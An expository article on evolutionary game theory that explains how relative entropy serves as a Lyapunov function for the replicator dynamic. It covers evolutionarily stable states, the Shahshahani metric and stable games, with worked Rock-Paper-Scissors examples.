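# Relative entropy and LaSalle's invariance principle in the stability theory of the replicator dynamic

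## Population games, the replicator dynamic and kinds of stability

The replicator dynamic is a differential equation that describes how the mix of strategies in a large population changes over time. Strategies that earn more than the population's average become more common, and those that earn less become rarer. The equation belongs to evolutionary game theory, which grew out of biologists' attempts to explain how animals of the same species settle conflicts. Economists later used the equation to model people who copy whoever is doing well.

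In many games, the population reaches an equilibrium under the replicator dynamic. This is hard to prove directly because the equation is nonlinear and can be solved explicitly only in special cases. The usual proofs instead use a quantity that depends on the current state and show that it decreases until the population reaches equilibrium. For the replicator dynamic, this quantity is relative entropy, a measure from information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another. In some games, relative entropy temporarily stops decreasing before the population reaches equilibrium, but a theorem by the mathematician Joseph LaSalle can often complete the proof.

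### Games played by a population

The population is so large that no single member's choice affects what the others earn, and each member uses one of n strategies. The population state x = (x_1, ..., x_n) lists the share of the population using each strategy. Shares are nonnegative and add up to one. The set X of all such vectors is the simplex, which is a line segment for two strategies, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. At a corner of the simplex everyone uses the same strategy. Some strategies are missing at states on the edges and sides, or faces, while the interior consists of the states at which every strategy is present.

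A population game is a continuous payoff function F on this simplex, where F_i(x) is the payoff to strategy i when the population is in state x. This definition and much of the vocabulary below follow Sandholm (2009), *Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics*. The average payoff in the population is x'F(x), the sum of the terms x_i F_i(x). Similarly, y'F(x) is the average payoff of a small group that mixes its strategies in the proportions y while the population as a whole is at x.

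The standard way to get such a game is random matching, where members of the population meet in pairs and play a two-player game. Strategy i earns A_ij against strategy j. Since a share x_j of the opponents uses strategy j, strategy i earns the sum over j of A_ij x_j on average. Hence F(x) = Ax, which is linear in the state x. Payoffs in other population games can be nonlinear. For example, a commuter's travel time on a road hardly changes while traffic is light but climbs steeply once the road nears its capacity.

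A state x* is a Nash equilibrium if all strategies in use at x* earn the same payoff and no unused strategy would earn more. Equivalently, y'F(x*) ≤ x*'F(x*) for every state y. Every population game has at least one Nash equilibrium.

Two of Sandholm's examples show what this definition leaves out. In the Hawk-Dove game, Hawks earn 2x_D − x_H and Doves earn x_D, so the payoffs are equal when half the population is of each type. In a coordination game where strategy 1 earns x_1 and strategy 2 earns 2x_2, the payoffs are equal when two thirds of the population use strategy 1. Both mixtures are Nash equilibria. If Hawks become slightly too common, they earn less than Doves, which should move the population back toward equilibrium. But if strategy 1 becomes slightly too common in the coordination game, it earns more than strategy 2, which should move the population further away.

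John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed a condition in 1973 that separates the two cases. In the form most useful here, x* is an evolutionarily stable state, or ESS, if

x*'F(y) > y'F(y) for every state y ≠ x* close enough to x*.

This means that a small group with the equilibrium mixture, introduced into a population that has shifted to y, would earn more than that population's average. The Hawk-Dove mixture meets this condition, since the left side exceeds the right by 2d² when the share of Hawks is off by d. The coordination mixture doesn't meet it, because the difference is −3d².

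Maynard Smith's own wording looks different. For every y other than x*, either x* earns more than y against x*, or the two tie against x* and x* earns more than y against y. Hofbauer et al. (1979), in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, showed that for linear payoffs the two versions agree, and the reason is short. Let a small fraction ε of a population at x* switch to y, so that the new state is z = (1 − ε)x* + εy. The advantage of x* over y in this new population is

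(1 − ε)(x*'Ax* − y'Ax*) + ε(x*'Ay − y'Ay),

which is positive for all small ε exactly when Maynard Smith's condition holds. And since x* − z = ε(x* − y), beating y in the population z is the same thing as beating z's own average. With nonlinear payoffs some care is necessary. The ε that works may shrink towards zero as y varies, and Sandholm describes a three-strategy game in which x* resists every single invader for small enough ε without being an ESS in the neighbourhood sense. The neighbourhood version is the one that the later proofs use.

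An ESS is always a Nash equilibrium, and no other Nash equilibrium lies close to it.

### The replicator dynamic

Maynard Smith and Price had in mind a population whose members all play the same mixed strategy, and they compared payoffs without specifying how the population changes over time. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, specified how a population changes when each member plays a pure strategy and different members may play different ones.

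Let n_i be the number of individuals using strategy i and N the size of the whole population. Offspring use their parent's strategy, and payoff is reproductive success, so n_i grows at the rate n_i F_i(x). Adding these up, N grows at the rate N x'F(x). The share x_i is n_i / N, and the quotient rule gives

dx_i/dt = x_i (F_i(x) − x'F(x)).

This is the replicator dynamic, in which the population size no longer appears. Only payoff differences matter, so adding the same amount to every strategy's payoff does not change the motion.

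Sandholm (2010), in *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics*, derives the replicator equation from imitation, without births or deaths. Each person occasionally compares payoffs with a randomly chosen other person and, if the other earns more, switches to that person's strategy with probability proportional to the difference. Encounters between users of i and users of j are proportional to x_i x_j, so the net flow from j to i is x_i x_j (F_i(x) − F_j(x)). Summing over j gives the replicator equation.

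On either reading, nobody can take up a strategy that nobody uses. The right-hand side of the equation has a factor x_i, so if x_i = 0, then dx_i/dt = 0 and strategy i stays absent. Conversely, a strategy that is present at the start is present at every later time, although its share may tend to zero. If a solution did reach x_i = 0 at some moment, it would meet another solution along which strategy i was always absent. Two different solutions cannot pass through the same state if payoffs are Lipschitz continuous. A solution therefore keeps exactly the same set of strategies present for all past and future time, so every face of the simplex is an invariant set.

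The dynamic can therefore have rest points that are not Nash equilibria. A state is a rest point whenever all the strategies in use earn the same payoff, whatever the absent ones would earn. Every corner is a rest point, since only one strategy is in use there. Taylor and Jonker call all rest points "equilibrium states", which is a wider class than the Nash equilibria. In an example of Sandholm's, strategy 1 always earns 1 and strategies 2 and 3 always earn 0. The only Nash equilibrium is the corner where everyone uses strategy 1, but every state on the opposite edge, where nobody uses it, is also a rest point.

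Those extra rest points are unstable, but a population that starts near one can take a while to move away. In the game just described, strategy 1 follows the logistic equation dx_1/dt = x_1(1 − x_1). It takes about 6.9 units of time to reach half the population starting from a share of one in a thousand, and about 13.8 starting from one in a million.

If a solution starting in the interior of the simplex converges to a rest point, that point is a Nash equilibrium. At any other rest point, some absent strategy would earn more than the average. By continuity, its growth rate stays above some positive constant k throughout a small neighbourhood of the point, so its share grows by a factor of at least e^(kt) during any time t that the solution spends there. The solution must therefore leave the neighbourhood, so it cannot converge to that point. Whether an interior solution converges at all has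 to be determined for each game.

### Kinds of stability

"Stable" has several meanings in this literature, and Lyapunov stability needs to be distinguished from asymptotic stability. A rest point x* is Lyapunov stable if solutions that start near it stay near it. More exactly, for every neighbourhood O of x* there is a neighbourhood O′ such that no solution starting in O′ leaves O. A rest point is attracting if all solutions that start close enough to it converge to it, and asymptotically stable if it is both Lyapunov stable and attracting.

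Attraction and Lyapunov stability do not imply each other. Suppose a point moves clockwise around a circle at a speed that falls to zero at only one place. Every solution converges to that resting place, but a solution that starts just past it must first travel around the entire circle, so the resting place is attracting but not Lyapunov stable. Taylor and Jonker define "stable" by convergence alone, and Hofbauer et al. define "asymptotically stable" the same way. Their theorems also hold under the stricter definition because their methods establish both properties, but a proof of convergence alone would not establish Lyapunov stability.

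Global asymptotic stability also needs a qualified definition for the replicator dynamic, because absent strategies stay absent. If x* uses Rock and the population starts without Rock, the population cannot approach x*. Convergence to x* from every state is therefore almost never possible, and solutions can at most converge from every state at which all the strategies used at x* are present. In what follows, "globally asymptotically stable" means that x* is Lyapunov stable and that every solution starting from such a state converges to it.

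The size of that set depends on the equilibrium. For an interior equilibrium x*, at which every strategy is in use, the set is the interior of the simplex. For an equilibrium at a corner, the set is much larger, since only one strategy has to be present. In the game where strategy 1 always earns more, the corner is globally asymptotically stable in this sense, and the starting states that do not converge to it are exactly those on the opposite edge.

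Taylor and Jonker's own global result has the same proviso. They state that, for ESSs of games with linear payoffs and under a mild regularity condition, the population returns after even a large disturbance, provided the disturbance has not wiped out a strategy that was in use before. As worded, this is too strong, because the proviso is necessary for convergence but in some games not sufficient. Both corners of the coordination game above are ESSs of this kind. If a tenth of the population starts on strategy 1, the state moves to the corner where everyone uses strategy 2, although strategy 1 was never absent.

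### The running example: Rock-Paper-Scissors

Let a win be worth w, a loss −l and a draw 0, with w and l both positive. With the strategies in the order Rock, Paper, Scissors, the payoff matrix A has the rows

(0, −l, w)
(w, 0, −l)
(−l, w, 0).

Rock, for instance, earns w x_S − l x_P. At the centre of the triangle, x* = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), all three strategies earn (w − l)/3, and this is the only Nash equilibrium whatever the values of w and l. The only other rest points are the three corners. The state moves from Rock towards Paper along the edge between them, from Paper towards Scissors along the next edge, and from Scissors back towards Rock along the last, so the boundary forms a cycle.

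Interior solutions circulate in the same direction, and their long-run behaviour depends on how w compares with l. If w is greater than l, which Sandholm calls good Rock-Paper-Scissors, they spiral inwards and converge to the centre. If w equals l, the standard zero-sum game, they follow closed loops around the centre, as Hofbauer et al. noted. The centre is then Lyapunov stable but not attracting, the reverse of the circle example. If w is less than l, the bad version, every interior solution except the one resting at the centre spirals outwards towards the boundary, staying longer and longer near each corner in turn.

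How could one prove any of this without solving the equation? The textbook first step is to linearise, that is, to replace the equation near the centre by its best linear approximation and compute the eigenvalues. Sandholm's formula for games with this rotational symmetry gives

(l − w)/6 ± i√3(l + w)/6.

The imaginary part accounts for the rotation. The real part is negative when w exceeds l, so nearby solutions spiral in, and positive when l exceeds w, so they spiral out. This proof covers only states near the centre, so it doesn't rule out a solution that starts further away and settles into a closed loop. When w equals l, the real part is zero, and the linear approximation cannot distinguish closed loops from a very slow spiral.

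A global argument needs a measure of distance from the centre that can be tracked along every solution. Straight-line distance is unsuitable because it can increase even along a solution that converges to the centre. For example, set w = 2 and l = 1, and start with half the population on Rock, a fifth on Paper and three tenths on Scissors. Rock earns 0.4, Paper 0.7 and Scissors −0.1, against an average of 0.31. Rock already exceeds its one-third share at the centre, and it is still growing because it earns more than the average. The squared distance to the centre is increasing at a rate of 0.0024 per unit of time, although the solution eventually converges there. Relative entropy, by contrast, decreases in this game at every interior state except the centre.

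## Relative entropy to an equilibrium and its rate of change

Let x* be a Nash equilibrium. The relative entropy from x* to the current state x is

H(x) = Σ x*_i log(x*_i / x_i),

where the sum runs over the strategies in use at x* and log is the natural logarithm. A strategy that is rarer than at equilibrium contributes a positive term, and one that is more common contributes a negative term. Information theorists also call H the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If everyone uses strategy 1 at x*, the sum has a single term and H(x) = log(1/x_1). For the centre of the Rock-Paper-Scissors triangle, H(x) = −(1/3) log(27 x_R x_P x_S).

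H is finite at every state where all the strategies of x* are present. Solutions never lose a strategy, so H stays finite along any solution that starts at such a state.

Some terms of the sum can be negative, so it isn't obvious that H itself can't be. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which a weighted average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the weighted average. With the equilibrium shares x*_i as weights,

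−H(x) = Σ x*_i log(x_i / x*_i)
≤ log Σ x*_i (x_i / x*_i)
= log Σ x_i
≤ log 1 = 0.

Hence H(x) ≥ 0, and H(x) = 0 only if both inequalities are equalities. Equality in Jensen's inequality holds only if the ratio x_i / x*_i is the same for every strategy in use at x*. Equality in the last line holds only if these strategies make up the whole population at x. The common ratio is then one, so x = x*.

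H also goes to infinity if a strategy in use at x* vanishes. The term for that strategy grows without bound as x_i tends to zero, and the other terms cannot offset it because each is at least x*_j log x*_j (since x_j is at most one), which is never below −0.37. So if H doesn't rise along a solution, the solution stays bounded away from every face on which a strategy of x* is missing. The disappearance of a strategy that x* doesn't use does not send H to infinity.

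### The derivative along a solution

To find how fast H changes, differentiate it along a solution of the replicator dynamic. The equilibrium shares are constants, so only the x_i vary:

dH/dt = −Σ (x*_i / x_i) dx_i/dt
= −Σ (x*_i / x_i) x_i (F_i(x) − x'F(x))
= −Σ x*_i (F_i(x) − x'F(x))
= −x*'F(x) + x'F(x)
= −(x* − x)'F(x).

The second line substitutes the replicator equation, and the fourth uses the fact that the x*_i add up to one. The third line is the important step. The x_i in the denominator, which comes from differentiating the logarithm, cancels the factor x_i in the replicator equation. This leaves an average of payoff differences with fixed weights.

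This is why x* has to come first in the definition. Relative entropy isn't symmetric, and with the arguments reversed it would be R(x) = Σ x_i log(x_i / x*_i). Like H, R is non-negative and zero only at x*. But for an interior equilibrium its derivative is

dR/dt = Σ x_i (F_i(x) − x'F(x)) log(x_i / x*_i),

in which nothing cancels, and the logarithms give each payoff difference a weight that changes with the state. Comparing the payoffs of x* and x does not settle the sign of this sum.

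Rock-Paper-Scissors shows the difference. Suppose that a win is worth 3 and a loss −2, and that the shares of Rock, Paper and Scissors are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The payoffs are then (−0.3, 1.6, −0.3), and the population's average is 0.27. The equilibrium mixture would earn (−0.3 + 1.6 − 0.3)/3, or about 0.3333. At this state H is about 0.2405, and

dH/dt = −(0.3333 − 0.27) ≈ −0.0633.

Rock and Scissors earn less than the average, so their shares are shrinking, and each adds 0.19 to the derivative. Paper's share is growing and contributes −0.4433, which makes the derivative negative. R is also falling, at a rate of 0.174.

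Exchanging the shares of Paper and Scissors gives the state (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The payoffs become (0.7, 1.2, −0.9), but the population's average payoff and the payoff to the equilibrium mixture do not change. H is again about 0.2405 and falls at the same rate, 0.0633, but R now rises at a rate of 0.077, even though the solution through this state converges to the centre.

The derivation does not require x* to be an equilibrium; that assumption matters only for the sign of the right-hand side. In *Relative Entropy in Biological Systems*, Baez and Pollard (2015) state the identity for an arbitrary fixed distribution and allow payoffs to depend on the sizes of the subpopulations as well as their shares.

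### The payoff advantage of the equilibrium mixture

The quantity (x* − x)'F(x) is the payoff advantage that a small group with the equilibrium mixture would have over a population at state x. H falls at a rate equal to this advantage, and it rises if the group does worse than the population. In Sandholm's terms, a state y can strictly invade x if (y − x)'F(x) > 0, and can weakly invade x if this quantity is at least zero. So H falls at exactly those states that x* can strictly invade.

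If every member of the group and all their offspring play the mixed strategy x*, the group's share s of the total grows according to ds/dt = s (x* − x)'F(x), as long as s is negligible. The logarithm of s rises as fast as H falls, so over any period the share multiplies by e raised to the total fall in H. Since H can't fall below zero, a group starting from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) in the example can never increase its share by more than a factor of e^0.2405, or about 1.27. Its advantage shrinks as the population approaches x*.

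An ESS has this advantage over every other state in some neighbourhood. For H to fall at states further away, the advantage has to hold there as well. Sandholm calls x* a globally evolutionarily stable state, or GESS, if

x*'F(y) > y'F(y) for every state y ≠ x*.

If the inequality holds with ≥ in place of >, x* is a globally neutrally stable state (GNSS). Every GESS is therefore an ESS and a GNSS.

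Every GNSS is a Nash equilibrium. For any state y, the state z = (1 − ε)x* + εy mixes a little of y into x*. Since x* − z = ε(x* − y), the GNSS inequality at z reduces to (x* − y)'F(z) ≥ 0. Letting ε go to zero gives x*'F(x*) ≥ y'F(x*), which is the Nash condition. A GESS is also the only Nash equilibrium of its game, because at any other state it would earn more than the average, which no mixture can do at a Nash equilibrium.

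By the derivative identity, H never increases if and only if x* is a GNSS. If x* is a GNSS, then dH/dt ≤ 0 wherever H is finite. Conversely, if H never increases, the GNSS inequality holds throughout the interior of the simplex, and it also holds on the faces because payoffs are continuous.

If x* is a GESS, H falls at every state where it is finite, except x* itself. The converse can fail, but only because of states on the faces where H is infinite. Suppose strategy 1 earns x_1 and strategy 2 always earns zero. Relative to the corner where everyone uses strategy 1, H falls at the rate x_1(1 − x_1), which is positive whenever both strategies are present. But if nobody uses strategy 1, both strategies earn zero and the GESS inequality becomes an equality. The corner is therefore a GNSS but not a GESS, even though H falls at every other state where it is finite. The converse always holds for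 an interior equilibrium of a game with linear payoffs. In that case the advantage of x* grows with the square of the distance from x* along any line, so if it is positive inside the simplex, it is also positive where the line reaches a face.

These conditions are easy to confuse with evolutionary stability. Baez (2012), in *Information Geometry (Part 11)*, gave the GNSS inequality as the condition for an evolutionarily stable state. Baez and Pollard later separated the two and called a GNSS a "dominant" mixed strategy. Being a GNSS does not imply being an ESS, or the reverse. In standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, the centre is a GNSS but not an ESS, because the equilibrium mixture always earns the average payoff. In the earlier coordination game, the corner where everyone uses strategy 1 is an ESS but not a GNSS, since H relative to that corner rises when fewer than two thirds of the population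 use strategy 1.

### The Shahshahani metric

Near an interior equilibrium, H behaves like a squared distance. Write x_i = x*_i + d_i, where the deviations d_i add up to zero. For small u, log(1 + u) is approximately u − u²/2, so each term of H becomes

−x*_i log(1 + d_i / x*_i) ≈ −d_i + d_i² / (2x*_i).

The linear parts cancel when the terms are added, which leaves

H(x) ≈ ½ Σ (x_i − x*_i)² / x*_i.

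At the Rock-Paper-Scissors state (0.35, 0.33, 0.32), the approximation gives 0.00070, against an exact value of 0.00069. At (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), much further from the centre, it gives 0.19 instead of 0.24. For an equilibrium on a face, the deviations of the strategies in use no longer sum to zero, so H has an additional linear term equal to the total share of the other strategies.

Dividing by x*_i gives the same absolute deviation more weight in a rare strategy. A deviation of one percentage point contributes fifty times as much for a strategy with an equilibrium share of 1% as for one with a share of 50%. Siavash Shahshahani introduced this way of measuring distance into population genetics in 1979. In the Shahshahani metric, a small step v from the state x has squared length Σ v_i² / x_i, so close to x* relative entropy is half the squared Shahshahani distance. In *The Kullback-Leibler Divergence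 as a Lyapunov Function for Incentive Based Game Dynamics*, Fryer (2012) derives the metric from the second-order expansion of relative entropy. Harper (2018) shows in *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* that it is the same as the Fisher information metric, which statisticians use to measure how easily data can distinguish two nearby distributions.

The mathematician Ethan Akin gave a way to draw this geometry by replacing each share x_i with 2√x_i. This maps the simplex onto part of a sphere of radius 2, where ordinary length equals Shahshahani length on the simplex. Sandholm explains that this suits the replicator dynamic because a rare strategy can only spread slowly at first under imitation, and the change of variable magnifies small changes in the shares of rare strategies.

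The metric gives the derivative identity a geometric form at every interior state, not only near x*. The squared length of a step v is Σ v_i² / x_i, and the inner product of two steps u and v is Σ u_i v_i / x_i. The angle between them is acute when this inner product is positive. If u is the displacement x* − x and v is the velocity dx/dt, the factor x_i cancels again and the inner product is (x* − x)'F(x). So H falls exactly when the angle in this metric between the direction of motion and the straight line to x* is acute. This explains the solution with w = 2, l = 1 and shares (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), which moved away from the centre in straight-line distance. The ordinary angle there is slightly obtuse, but the Shahshahani angle is acute, and H falls at a rate of 0.0233.

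Other measures of distance play a similar role for other dynamics. *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (2020) matches relative entropy with the replicator dynamic and squared Euclidean distance with the projection dynamic. Under the projection dynamic, the population moves as directly as it can in the direction of the payoff vector.

The geometry alone doesn't make H decrease. Fryer describes the replicator dynamic as a gradient flow of the Shahshahani metric, meaning that it follows the direction of steepest ascent of some function. This requires the payoffs to be the partial derivatives of a single function, as Harper's statement of the theorem makes clear. If F(x) = Ax and A is symmetric, the payoffs meet this condition, and the function is half the average payoff. The payoffs of standard Rock-Paper-Scissors don't meet it. Its solutions travel in closed loops, and no function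 can increase all the way around a loop.

### Origins of the function

Evolutionary game theorists first used H in disguise. To prove that an ESS is asymptotically stable, Hofbauer et al. worked in 1979 with the product

V(x) = Π x_i^(x*_i),

in which each share is raised to the power of its equilibrium value. The logarithm of V is Σ x*_i log x_i, which equals −H(x) plus a constant. V therefore has its maximum at x* and rises whenever H falls. Its growth rate, (dV/dt)/V, is the payoff advantage (x* − x)'F(x). As Harper remarks, the connection with information isn't apparent in this form.

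Sandholm credits the convergence result for games with linear payoffs and an interior ESS to both Hofbauer et al. and Zeeman, whose *Population Dynamics from Game Theory* (1980) studies the same equations as models of animal behaviour and molecular kinetics. Akin proved versions of the result from 1979 onwards. By 1982 he was describing the function as a Kullback-Leibler distance, and in 1990 he extended the result to nonlinear payoffs.

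Bomze (1991), in *Cross entropy minimization in uninvadable states of complex populations*, looked for a quantity that selection optimises. If payoffs don't depend on the state of the population, the average payoff never falls, and selection can be said to maximise it. This is not true in general when payoffs depend on the state, and theorists had turned from optimality to stability. Bomze showed that selection still reduces the relative entropy from a state that satisfies the ESS inequality in a neighbourhood, at least when the population is close to that state. He called this quantity cross entropy and described the result as an "order stabilizing" effect of evolution.

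Ecologists had a function of this kind much earlier. In the 1920s, Vito Volterra studied equations for the numbers N_1 of a prey species and N_2 of its predator. The two populations rise and fall in cycles around an equilibrium (N*_1, N*_2), and along each cycle the sum

Σ c_i [N_i − N*_i − N*_i log(N_i / N*_i)]

stays constant, with positive weights c_i that depend on how strongly the species affect each other. Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026), in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*, use the same expression with all weights equal to one as their Lyapunov function for the replicator equation. For population shares, the sums of N_i and N*_i are both one. The linear terms cancel, and the expression is exactly H. Baez and Pollard use the same linear terms to extend relative entropy to populations that don't add up to one, because without them it could be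 negative. The resemblance between the two theories isn't a coincidence, since dividing the Lotka-Volterra equations by the total population produces a replicator equation.

### Selection as information gain

In information theory, H(x) is the information gained by someone who believes the distribution is x and then learns that it is x*. In Baez and Pollard's coin example, a person who thinks the coin is fair and is told that it landed heads gains log 2, or one bit, while a person already certain of heads gains nothing. For a population, H(x) is the information it has "left to learn" before it reaches equilibrium. In the Rock-Paper-Scissors example, H(x) is about 0.35 bits at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

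Harper (2010), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, calls H the "potential information" and supports this reading by comparing the replicator dynamic to Bayes' theorem. In the version of the dynamic with separate generations, a strategy's new share is its old share times its payoff, divided by the average payoff. In Bayes' theorem, the new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability times the likelihood of the evidence under that hypothesis, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. The formulas match term by term, with shares as probabilities and payoffs as likelihoods. The main difference is that the likelihoods in Bayes' theorem are given, while a strategy's payoff can depend on the shares of all the others and so can change as the population changes.

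This reading explains where a function like H might come from and why it is non-negative, and it helps in finding similar functions for other dynamics. But the proof that H falls doesn't use it and depends entirely on the payoff inequality. If that inequality fails, the population moves away from the equilibrium. For example, if the stakes are swapped so that a win is worth 2 and a loss −3, H rises at a rate of 0.0633 at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), even though the centre is still the only Nash equilibrium. *Oscillatory equilibrium in asymmetric evolutionary games* (2024) is therefore too broad when it describes a general principle that relative entropy decreases near an equilibrium point, because the decrease is guaranteed near an ESS but not near every Nash equilibrium.

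If individuals switched between strategies at fixed rates, regardless of payoffs, their behavior would be a Markov process of the kind Baez and Pollard treat. The relative entropy between any two solutions would then never increase, whatever the rates. If one solution were a steady state, relative entropy would be non-increasing with its arguments in either order. Under the replicator dynamic, by contrast, whether relative entropy increases depends on the game and on the order of the arguments.

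Shannon entropy, −Σ x_i log x_i, measures how evenly a population is spread over its strategies. Its definition needs no reference equilibrium, but it can rise or fall over time. Baez points out that this happens even when payoffs are constant. Suppose strategy 1 always earns 1, strategy 2 always earns 0, and a tenth of the population starts on strategy 1. Shannon entropy rises until the population is evenly split and then falls towards zero, while H relative to the corner where everyone uses strategy 1 falls the whole time. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, Shannon entropy equals log 3 minus the reversed relative entropy R. With w = 3 and l = 2, it therefore rises at a rate of 0.174 at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and falls at a rate of 0.077 at (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), although both solutions end at the centre.

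## Which games make relative entropy fall

Relative entropy never increases along a solution if the equilibrium x* is a GNSS. If x* is a GESS, relative entropy decreases at every other state where it is finite. Checking either condition directly requires finding x* and comparing payoffs at every state of the simplex. In a large class of games, both conditions follow from a property of the payoff function that one can test without knowing x*.

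### Stable games

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, call a population game stable if

(y − x)'(F(y) − F(x)) ≤ 0 for all states x and y.

The game is strictly stable if the inequality is strict whenever x and y differ, and null stable if equality always holds. The vector y − x has positive entries for strategies that are more common at y than at x, and negative entries for those that are less common. The inequality therefore means that when the population moves from x to y, the payoffs of the growing strategies do not rise more, on balance, than those of the shrinking ones.

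"Stable" here describes the payoffs, not the solutions of any differential equation. Many later papers use "contractive" instead, including *Passivity, No-Regret, and Convergent Learning in Contractive Games* (2025). This name comes from the projection dynamic, which moves the state as nearly as possible in the direction of the payoff vector. The squared distance between two interior solutions x and y of this dynamic changes at the rate 2(y − x)'(F(y) − F(x)), which is never positive in a stable game, so the distance never grows.

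In a stable game, every Nash equilibrium x* is a GNSS. With x = x*, the stability inequality becomes

(y − x*)'F(y) ≤ (y − x*)'F(x*).

The right-hand side is at most zero because x* is a Nash equilibrium. Hence x*'F(y) ≥ y'F(y) for every state y, which is the GNSS condition. If the game is strictly stable, the inequality is strict for every y other than x*, so x* is a GESS and the only Nash equilibrium.

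Every GNSS is also a Nash equilibrium, so the two sets are the same in a stable game. For each fixed y, the GNSS inequality is linear in x*, so any mixture of two GNSSs is also a GNSS. The equilibria of a stable game therefore form a convex set, such as a single point or a line segment. The earlier coordination game has three isolated equilibria (the two corners and the mixture between them), so it can't be stable.

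### The derivative test

For differentiable payoffs, let DF(x) be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which F_i changes as x_j grows. Any change in the population state is a vector z whose entries sum to zero, because some strategies gain the users that others lose. A game with continuously differentiable payoffs is stable if and only if

z'DF(x)z ≤ 0 for every state x and every z whose entries sum to zero.

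Every stable game passes this test. For an interior state x and a small ε, the stability inequality applied to x and x + εz says that ε²z'DF(x)z plus terms smaller than ε² is at most zero. Dividing by ε² and letting ε go to zero gives z'DF(x)z ≤ 0, which extends to the boundary by continuity. Conversely, a game that passes the test everywhere is stable, because (y − x)'(F(y) − F(x)) is the average of (y − x)'DF(w)(y − x) over the points w on the line segment from x to y, and none of these values is positive. If z'DF(x)z is negative for every x and every nonzero z, the same argument shows that the game is strictly stable.

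Hofbauer and Sandholm call this property self-defeating externalities. When a few people switch from strategy i to strategy j in a stable game, the payoff to j cannot rise by more than the payoff to i. Both payoffs may rise or both may fall. In the Hawk-Dove game, where Hawks earn 2x_D − x_H and Doves earn x_D, a share ε switching from Dove to Hawk lowers the payoff of Hawks by 3ε and that of Doves by ε. Further switches become less attractive, and the game is strictly stable. In the coordination game, a share ε switching from strategy 2 to strategy 1 raises the payoff of strategy 1 by ε and lowers that of strategy 2 by 2ε, which makes further switches more attractive.

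With three or more strategies, it isn't enough to test switches between pairs. Consider the payoff matrix with the rows

(0, 5, 1)
(5, 0, 1)
(1, 1, 0).

A switch between any two strategies passes the test, with z'Az equal to −10 or −2. But if a share ε moves from strategy 3 and splits equally between strategies 1 and 2, the payoffs of strategies 1 and 2 each rise by 1.5ε, while that of strategy 3 rises by only ε, so the game is not stable.

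Relative entropy falls in this game all the same. The only Nash equilibrium has half the population on strategy 1 and half on strategy 2. If s is the combined share of these two strategies, the payoff advantage of the equilibrium mixture is

½(1 − s)(2 + s) + (5/2)(x_1 − x_2)²,

which is positive at every other state. The equilibrium is therefore a GESS, and stability is a sufficient condition for H to fall but not a necessary one.

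Two other conditions also guarantee a GNSS. Sandholm calls a game pseudostable if x can weakly invade y whenever y cannot strictly invade x. No state can strictly invade a Nash equilibrium, so in a pseudostable game every Nash equilibrium can weakly invade every other state, which makes it a GNSS. In *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games*, Avramopoulos (2014) studies monotropic games, which have a unique Nash equilibrium that is a GNSS. The game above is monotropic but not stable, and a stable game with several equilibria is not monotropic. Monotropic games satisfy by definition the inequality that the relative-entropy argument needs, whereas the derivative test is a way to prove it.

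### Games with a payoff matrix

Under random matching F(x) = Ax, so DF(x) = A at every state and there is only one matrix to test. If x* is an interior equilibrium, all strategies earn the same against it, so (x* − x)'Ax* = 0 for every state x. Subtracting this from the payoff advantage of x* gives

(x* − x)'Ax = −(x − x*)'A(x − x*).

The left-hand side is the rate at which H falls. Since x* is in the interior, every vector z whose entries sum to zero is a multiple of x − x* for some state x. So when payoffs are linear and the equilibrium is interior, H never rises if and only if the game is stable. If a game has a GNSS but is not stable, as in the example above, then the equilibrium is on the boundary or payoffs are nonlinear.

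The same identity shows that a matrix game with an interior ESS is strictly stable. By the definition of an ESS, the left-hand side is positive at every state x ≠ x* near x*. For any nonzero z whose entries sum to zero, the state x* + εz is close to x* when ε is small, so the identity gives ε²z'Az < 0 and hence z'Az < 0. Sandholm credits John Haigh with first noticing this connection in 1975. This connection explains why an interior ESS attracts every interior solution in the theorems of Hofbauer et al. and Zeeman. When payoffs are linear, a condition on the states near x* extends to the whole simplex. An ESS on the boundary doesn't guarantee stability. For example, both corners of the coordination game are ESSs, but the game isn't stable.

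Only the symmetric part of A affects the test, because z'Az = ½z'(A + A')z. In Rock-Paper-Scissors with a win worth w and a loss −l, the matrix A + A' has zeros on the diagonal and w − l everywhere else. Multiplying it by a vector z gives, in each position i, w − l times the sum of the other entries. When the entries of z sum to zero, that sum is −z_i, and so

(A + A')z = −(w − l)z.

Every such z is an eigenvector with the eigenvalue −(w − l), which is a double eigenvalue because these vectors form a plane. The game is therefore strictly stable if w > l, null stable if w = l, and not stable if w < l. The rate of change of relative entropy is

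dH/dt = −½(w − l) Σ (x_i − 1/3)².

In the earlier example, H fell equally fast at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) because the two states are at the same straight-line distance from the centre.

For other matrices, one can subtract the row and column averages from A + A' and add back the overall average. The all-ones vector is always an eigenvector of the resulting matrix, with eigenvalue zero. The game is stable if none of the other n − 1 eigenvalues is positive, strictly stable if all of them are negative, and null stable if all of them are zero.

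### Classes of stable games

Some well-known kinds of game are always stable, each for a different reason.

In a symmetric zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so A' = −A and z'Az = 0 for every z. The game is therefore null stable, and relative entropy from an interior equilibrium stays constant. Standard Rock-Paper-Scissors is the usual example.

Any matrix A is the sum of a symmetric matrix ½(A + A'), which gives both players the same payoff, and a zero-sum matrix ½(A − A'). Only the symmetric part determines whether the game is stable. For instance, good Rock-Paper-Scissors is standard Rock-Paper-Scissors with stakes of (w + l)/2, plus a game in which both players earn (w − l)/2 whenever their choices differ. Its symmetric part makes H fall, while its zero-sum part makes solutions rotate.

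In a **war of attrition**, two animals compete for a resource worth v by waiting. An animal using strategy i gives up once waiting has cost it c_i, where c_1 ≤ c_2 ≤ ... ≤ c_n. The animal prepared to wait longer gets the resource, and both incur the cost of the shorter wait. If they choose the same time, they share the resource. Bishop and Cannings proved in 1978 that this game passes the test for stability.

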